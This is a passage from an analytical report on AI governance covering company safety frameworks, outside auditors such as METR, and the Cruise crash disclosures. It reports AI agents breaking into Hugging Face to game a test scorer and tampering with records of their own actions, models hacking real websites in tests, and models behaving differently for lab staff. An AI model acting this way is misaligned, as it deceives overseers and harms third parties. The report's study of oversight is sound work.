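Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms. All but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers.

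This is fairly good evidence that contractors didn't misuse the models on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that no single careful person misused them, because that person might have split a dangerous question into many innocent-looking ones. The review also relied on one of Anthropic's own models to detect such a person.

Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. thezvi summarises its new assessment of the risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible. Anthropic's main worry about the gap was that there might be others like it.

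#### Did the process fail or work?

The process clearly failed as protection. The classifiers were the main safeguard to come out of the first real if-then decision, and for eleven months a large group of people could get around them without trying. Anthropic published its February risk report in the middle of that period, so the report's description of the company's defences was wrong in an important respect. A reader who compared the report with the policy would have found no problem.

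The strict version of the policy was in force for about nine of those eleven months. Critics of version 3 might therefore be overestimating what the old promise achieved, because a firm commitment to a safeguard does little if nobody checks that the safeguard covers everyone who uses the model.

The process worked better as a way of telling the public about failures. Version 3 requires each risk report to discuss noteworthy cases where the company's protections differed from its earlier descriptions. Anthropic followed that rule when silence would have been easier, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. The same report disclosed that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that some agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. The report left thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, with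 a somewhat better opinion of Anthropic, on the assumption that it hadn't left out something worse.

But disclosure was slow. Anthropic turned the classifiers on in April and the public found out in August, because the policy ties these disclosures to the next scheduled report. A contractor's employer or a government biosecurity office might have wanted to know in May. Requiring notice within, say, 30 days of finding a serious gap would easily fix this.

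The process was also better at explaining failures than at finding them. In a second case thezvi cites, Anthropic ran 141,006 tests in which a model unintentionally had open internet access, and the model broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. More broadly, thezvi objects that "these mistakes often stick around so long" and affect so many interactions.

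An internal auditor might have found the filter gap sooner, but only by starting from a list of every way to reach the models, because the classifiers' logs didn't include the unfiltered traffic. The yearly outside review might not have helped, since it covers only procedure. The Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

### When Anthropic's safeguards cost money

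Customers had the opposite problem from the contractors, because the filters on Claude Fable 5 blocked too much legitimate biology. Anthropic therefore cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026, a week before the risk report. It still blocked work with both peaceful and military uses, such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

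This isn't necessarily a retreat, because a filter that blocks a student's question about photosynthesis does no good, and people who run into too many false alarms may switch to a model with no filter. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the change made the model more dangerous. To show that, Anthropic would need to report what share of harmful requests got through before and after the change. A procedure for loosening a safeguard should require that comparison, just as a procedure for releasing a model requires tests.

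The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can stop a release, but commercial pressure on them will probably increase once Anthropic has public shareholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody can test this from documents alone. The best evidence would be a case where Anthropic delayed a finished product for safety reasons and lost sales, with a record of who decided.

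### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has kept more of the if-then structure. It published its Preparedness Framework as a draft in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers three model abilities: helping make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it now handles mainly through its rules on how models should behave and how customers may use them.

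Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

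OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board's safety committee can overrule them. Separating the advice from the decision is useful because it leaves a record whenever leaders reject the group's advice, though the public doesn't see that record.

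OpenAI has sometimes followed the framework even when doing so was burdensome. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological risk. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm, but it added the safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute shows why a company shouldn't be the only one to interpret its own rules. OpenAI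 may have described its original intention accurately, but outsiders could rely only on the text.

The Hugging Face attack revealed a gap in when the framework's requirements apply. The requirements for a High model apply largely at release, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. A company can therefore follow its release procedure fully and still have an accident before release.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it must keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's approach because OpenAI's if-then rule stays in place until another developer releases such a system.

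### Google's weapons pledge and its safety framework

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published AI Principles that listed seven objectives and four uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Google also set up a review process, and by December 2018 it had carried out more than 100 reviews of products and deals. It had also decided not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked out how to prevent abuse. Competitors were already selling the technology, so Google was visibly giving up business. Google had less success with outside oversight. In 2019 it announced an external advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after employees protested about some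 of the members.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

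There are decent arguments for Google's decision to replace its pledge against AI weapons. A ban on weapons may rule out systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a city. The old wording was also debatable, because it covered technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, so Google could sell cloud computing to an army without breaking it. Still, the old pledge was much easier to check than its replacement, because reporters and employees could recognise a contract for a targeting system, while lawyers could disagree for years about whether a use respects international law.

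Google and Anthropic both pointed to competition, but the argument works less well for weapons. Anthropic's promise was meant to reduce the total risk, so it matters whether other developers would cancel out the benefit. People who refuse to build weapons often do so because they don't want to take part, and that reason still applies if someone else builds them. The employees who protested in 2018 could reasonably feel that Google had answered a different objection from theirs.

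On the same day that it withdrew a pledge about ordinary military risks, Google strengthened its procedures for catastrophic ones by publishing a second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google tests for warning signs below each level. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which internal councils review. A third version, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and extended safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally.

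The alert threshold is sensible because protections take months to build. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, although Google judged that it hadn't reached the critical level. But the margin between the two levels has to be large enough to cover the next improvement, which is hard to estimate. Anthropic's early policy required a similar buffer, and in 2024 the company admitted that it couldn't measure this buffer with confidence.

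Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation some weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental, but 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the promise it made in Seoul. Calling a model experimental shouldn't delay its safety report if millions of people can use it.

### AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit

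AstraZeneca uses AI to look for new drugs and analyse clinical data, and doesn't train frontier models. Its experience is useful because the stakes of each decision were more ordinary, and researchers could watch people try to apply ethics principles. The company adopted principles for data and AI in 2020. To apply them, it wrote company-wide rules and a playbook for developers, set up an advisory service for staff, and created a board for hard cases. In 2021 it hired an outside firm to do an ethics-based audit, which compares what an organisation does with the principles it has adopted.

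Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, then both at Oxford, followed the process for a year. They found that the hardest problems were familiar from other kinds of corporate governance and had little to do with philosophy or algorithms.

The first was deciding which systems counted as AI. If the definition includes every statistical model, a team with a simple spreadsheet formula has to fill in the same forms as one that uses AI to select patients for a trial. If the definition is too narrow, teams can avoid the rules by describing their product differently.

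Consistency was also difficult because AstraZeneca's business units have a lot of independence, and a procedure that suits laboratory researchers may make little sense to a sales department. A central office can write one standard, but each unit will have its own tools, deadlines and existing checks. Mökander and his co-authors at AstraZeneca advised other companies to build on the procedures staff already follow, rather than add a separate one for ethics.

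Staff also needed continuing training and communication to know that the rules existed and what they were for. Finally, the company could count completed reviews and trained employees fairly easily, but it struggled to show that patients were better off or that a harmful system would otherwise have gone ahead.

The study covers a single company that volunteered for the audit and funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, so it may understate how much resistance auditors would meet elsewhere. The audit was also more a review of management than a technical test of every system. Even so, the company is unlikely to have invented such mundane difficulties, since they don't make it look good.

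### What the working procedures have in common

The procedures that worked best started without anyone having to report a concern. Anthropic has to publish a risk report within six months of the last one whether or not its managers are worried, and that routine revealed the filter gap. Capability thresholds are better targeted, but someone has to judge whether a model has crossed them, often just before a launch. A company probably needs both, because scheduled reports are due even when it is too optimistic about its risks.

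The better procedures also identify who made a decision. At Anthropic, two identifiable people approve each risk report, and at OpenAI the leaders have to accept or reject a written recommendation. A director or a court can then ask a particular person why they went ahead, which a principle alone doesn't make possible. The decision may still be wrong, and in both companies the chief executive is also responsible for revenue.

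All three frontier developers allow themselves exceptions if competitors are less careful. Google wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Each exception is defensible on its own, but together they could leave every company waiting for the others. A law or agreement that bound all of them would remove the reason for these exceptions, and Anthropic says that third-party oversight of all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations.

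Companies had the most trouble with the scope of their rules. AstraZeneca's staff had to work out which systems their rules applied to, OpenAI's framework didn't cover tests well enough, and Anthropic's filters didn't run on the contractors' platforms. Each company had a reasonable rule but hadn't settled, or hadn't checked, where it applied. The remedy is to keep an up-to-date list of every model, every group of people who can use it and every safeguard that is supposed to apply, and to have someone outside the team that runs the safeguards compare the list with what is switched on.

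## Outside reviewers and their independence

An internal auditor can check which of the safeguards a company lists are switched on. But the company employs that auditor, and the public learns only what the company decides to publish. Internal auditors may also share their colleagues' assumptions. If everyone at a company believes that its test environment has no internet connection, the auditor may believe it too. An outside reviewer is more likely to ask whether that is true, and has less to lose by reporting an unwelcome answer.

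Outside reviewers sometimes help before they examine anything. When Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026, it found three break-ins by its models but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic discovered the gap itself because it had to put together a complete set of records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

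### The parts of independence

A reviewer may be independent in some ways and not in others. The main questions are who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access, who can cut material from the report or block its publication, and who might hire the reviewer next.

The most familiar threat to reviewers' independence is being paid by the company they review. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from it for auditing and about $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues take Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Such dependence is hard to avoid in frontier AI, where only a handful of companies need an audit.

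The prospect of future work can influence a reviewer as much as present pay, because someone who hopes for another contract or a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

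A company that sets the scope of a review can get an honest report that leaves out the company's worst problem. If it also controls access, it can weaken the review without refusing any request, for instance by handing over too many documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

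A company may have the right to veto a report's publication or to redact passages from it. Redaction is much less harmful if the reviewer can tell readers that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

### Boeing's self-certification

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and key officials at the regulator didn't know how powerful Boeing had made that software during development.

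Brundage and colleagues draw two lessons from this. First, commercial pressure can override safety concerns when a company certifies itself or the regulator delegates the audit to it. Second, auditors have to do their own technical work, because a company's assurances aren't enough. Boeing had an outside regulator with the legal power to ground the aircraft, but that regulator relied too heavily on what Boeing told it.

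AI companies are, if anything, less constrained than aircraft makers, which work to detailed certification standards that took decades to develop. A frontier developer largely writes its own safety framework, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. But the aircraft case is better evidence against self-certification than for any particular replacement, since an outside auditor who trusted an AI company's account of its own tests would repeat the regulator's mistake.

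### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Covering internal models is important because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, which an audit of released products would not have covered.

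The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) express how much confidence an audit justifies. The table applies them to a hypothetical claim that a company tested every model it released last year for unauthorised hacking.

| Level | What the auditors take on trust | What they could conclude about the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company tells them | The tests of one model look sound, and the results fit the company's account | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
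| AAL-2 | Less, because they see more internal evidence and look at the whole company | The release process requires the test, and the records they checked show that staff ran it | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Little, because they check most claims directly | Every release they could identify had a genuine test | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | So little that they can rule out significant deception | The company hasn't hidden a release or forged a record | Not yet feasible |

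At the second level, auditors would have a good chance of catching an honest mistake, but a company determined to deceive them could probably still do so. Even the first level, AAL-1, is unusual. In December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the same access as any customer. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

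The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not the company's safety. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company is reckless. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

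Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and might get more work if companies adopted the proposal. The levels are just as useful for comparing audits, but readers have a reason to look for other evidence on how much auditing AI needs.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, on different terms. In May 2026, it examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, but it judged the company's own evidence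 inadequate. Without METR's review, a reader could easily have missed that Anthropic had not shown its conclusion to be right, even though it probably was.

In the autumn, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and a METR team moved into the company's offices. The table compares the terms.

| | October review | November review | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
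| Subject | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Automated AI research | Safety practices, incidents and the alignment of models, including during training |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | The private risk report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Access similar to an employee's |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had | Redact some sensitive information, but no veto |

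The October review was the weakest of the three. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication, so the veto seems to have done no harm here. But readers know this only because the review was published, and they might never learn of a vetoed one. A run of favourable published reviews would therefore mean less if the company could have blocked the others.

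METR had far more to work with in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

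METR had this access and partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold, so small differences in estimates of the speedup matter. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested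 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's figures don't settle the question. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The disagreement was therefore more about how openly Anthropic had described its uncertainty than about whether it had crossed a line. An outsider can judge that openness only by reading both versions.

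### Conclusions without the evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

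Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because detailed evidence of how a company has doubled its pace of progress might help competitors do the same. Still, the company decides what counts as confidential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

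An outside review can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from what it noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably matters, since a weakness in monitoring is easier to describe without revealing how to train a better model.

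Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks published evidence is more important than verification for now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside reviewers to act more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the data as possible. Other experts could then judge the reviewer as well as the company, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer.

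Her argument is strongest for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. Many other claims are easy to verify, such as whether Anthropic's filters were running on its contractors' platforms. When evidence really must stay secret, a second team with the same access could check whether the first team's conclusions follow from it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

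### A review whose scope the company chose

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning.

Within those limits, METR and Redwood found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Many people had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but they already knew how to produce them. The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions. Trying to trick the scorer is more worrying than trying to steal answers, and METR and Redwood probably couldn't have discovered this motive without the raw reasoning.

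But the most serious management failures fell outside the chosen week, including the missed warning sign in late May and OpenAI's slowness to trace the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's public report covered the period before and after the attack, but there the company was reporting on its own decisions, which were in question. OpenAI's choice of week may have been sensible, because most of the agents' activity happened then and a short investigation needs limits. An independent reviewer would at least have been free to follow the evidence back to May.

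METR separately tested how well OpenAI monitors its AI agents, and in October 2026 published the weaknesses it found. By then OpenAI had dismissed METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, in a dispute over how he had handled information. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, outside reviewers depend on people inside the company who feel free to talk to them.

### Evaluators inside the company

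On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished the work for its November review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a veto. They work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

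Embedded evaluators can ask an engineer a question over lunch, and they may notice a problem that no document request would have uncovered. They are also more likely to become friends with the people they evaluate. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

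Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has given METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't revoke its supervisors' powers, because they come from law.

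Legal authority alone doesn't prevent capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he reported in 2009 that its staff, who had the legal authority METR lacks, had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating a company's review team every year or so would help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

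Employee-like access might even distort the evidence. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which models tended to be more cautious and reason more critically when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but evaluators who use staff accounts should also test models through ordinary customer accounts, because otherwise they may see only the models' best behavior.

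Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward fit because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help its clients adopt Claude, so it earns money when businesses trust Anthropic's models. Accenture is large enough not to need that income, and its auditors may work separately from its consultants. But Arthur Andersen also did both auditing and consulting for Enron, and Anthropic should explain how it manages the conflict.

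### Who qualifies as an auditor

The White House accord doesn't specify the outside auditor's role, what independence requires, or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, give it a narrow scope, and still announce a favourable result.

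Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would like the industry to set minimum qualifications and use accreditation where appropriate. Her firm stands to gain from this, but the gap she describes is real, and anyone can check that the accord contains no definition. Accredited firms know how to examine records and internal controls but may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Accreditation based only on the first skill could exclude some of the researchers best able to find serious problems. Mixed teams seem a better answer, and Desai also thinks that both kinds of expertise are necessary.

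Even a qualified auditor may do more for the company than for the public. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could have this effect. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it applies to their tools.

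An audit can also protect a company in court. Brundage and colleagues list this as a benefit, since a company or its customers could use a credible audit to show that they had taken reasonable care. That is fair if the audit was thorough. But if the company chose the auditor, narrowed the scope and redacted the evidence, a person harmed by its model would have little means of challenging a favourable report. One safeguard would be to let a company rely on an audit in court only if it gave the other side the terms of the engagement and the full report, under a confidentiality order where necessary.

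### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the terms on which auditors are hired affect what they report comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

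They took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 to the new system, leaving the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee set in advance.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, which is known as back-checking.
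- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

The researchers also measured pollution at plants in the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter from boiler chimneys, when 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. Across pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

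The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is the more important result, because better reports are of little use if nobody acts on them.

Random assignment, central payment and back-checks began together, so the design doesn't show which change mattered most. A company or government that copied only one of them might not get the same effect.

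#### How far the result carries over to AI

AI auditors and pollution auditors face similar incentives. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and the auditor knows this, so AI auditors would probably be influenced too. To reduce this pressure, six companies, for example, could pay into a pool, and a body they didn't control could assign the auditors and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

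But a pollution auditor has a much easier job than an AI reviewer. Particulate matter has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so a back-check can show that a reading was false. Two competent teams could examine the same AI model and honestly disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold for automated research, as Anthropic and METR did. The suspicious pattern in Gujarat was visible only across hundreds of plants, so one AI company's estimate of just under two, against a threshold of two, isn't evidence of cheating.

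Random assignment also needs many auditors to draw from, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well. A company would soon have met all of them, and each would know it was likely to be assigned to that company again. Back-checking is easier to transfer to AI because it needs only two qualified teams. It works best on factual questions, such as whether a company ran a test on the version it released.

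Central payment would help with commercial auditors but would change little for METR, which already takes no money from Anthropic. METR does depend on Anthropic for access, which a payment pool can't provide. The law also required the plants in Gujarat to have an audit, and the plants reported to a regulator that could punish them. Frontier developers have promised under the accord to invite an outside reviewer, but they can still choose whom to invite back.

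## Dealing openly with regulators

A company can't opt out of having a regulator the way it can decide not to invite METR back. Officials can demand documents, suspend a permit or go to court, but they still depend on the company for much of what they know, because its engineers have the logs and understand them.

### What openness requires

An AI company that deals openly with a regulator does five things:

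- It discloses its safety framework, including who makes the decisions.
- It reports incidents quickly, even if it doesn't yet fully understand them.
- It answers questions fully, and volunteers facts that an official would obviously ask about if they knew of them.
- It corrects earlier statements that turn out to be wrong or incomplete.
- It keeps records that an official can inspect without relying on the company's summary.

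Publicity differs from openness with regulators because the company chooses what to tell the public and can usually leave out the rest. Lobbying is a legitimate way to try to influence the rules, but a company that lobbies is telling officials what it wants rather than what its systems have done. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's SB 53. By contrast, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026. A company could lobby in either direction without disclosing any incidents. A rough test of openness is whether officials learn anything that could count against the company.

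### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a driverless taxi company majority-owned by General Motors, is a useful test case because it did some of these things properly but still failed to tell regulators the most important fact about a crash. It filed its first report on the crash on time and gave one regulator a complete video within hours.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

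The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires a report on such a crash within a day and an update on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), neither of Cruise's first two reports mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

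Cruise had also briefed officials in person. On the morning of 3 October, its staff met the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and waited for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

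The missing facts were the ones that reflected worst on Cruise's technology. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to analyse the crash, found that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either. But an attentive human would not have driven on afterwards. The car drove on because its software mistook the collision for a side impact, which called for pulling over rather than an emergency stop. An error in its map also kept it from recognising that it was already in the right lane to stop.

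### What the company's own inquiry found

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates driverless taxis.

More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the briefings on 3 October. It was "the biggest issue", according to notes from a preparatory meeting. Around midday, engineers presented a detailed analysis to senior managers, including the chief executive, but nobody called NHTSA or the DMV to make sure the regulators knew about the dragging.

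Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Executives concentrated on correcting early news stories that wrongly said the Cruise car had caused the accident. They sent journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and kept doing so after they had the full version. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) quotes a message from a Cruise spokesman: "We have no obligation to share anything with the press." He may have been right about the law, but Cruise's publicity also shaped what its staff told regulators, who were entitled to much more information than the press.

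The inquiry did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. The strongest evidence against such intent was that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, which showed the dragging, the day after the crash. Some evidence suggested that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging, but the law firm that ran the inquiry said this didn't establish an intent to deceive.

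In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the agreement, which lets Cruise avoid prosecution if it meets certain conditions for three years. The charge is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's conclusion about the motives of Cruise's staff. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, and this one concerned a written report rather than the meetings. But Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors, and it didn't interview the regulators. Its account of what the staff knew is detailed and often damning, so it deserves more trust than its conclusion about their motives.

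### The penalties

| Authority | Penalty | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | None in money | Suspended the driverless permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Cruise had to provide collision reports |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | A plan to improve reporting, regular safety reports and quarterly meetings, for at least two years |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A safety compliance programme and annual reports for three years |

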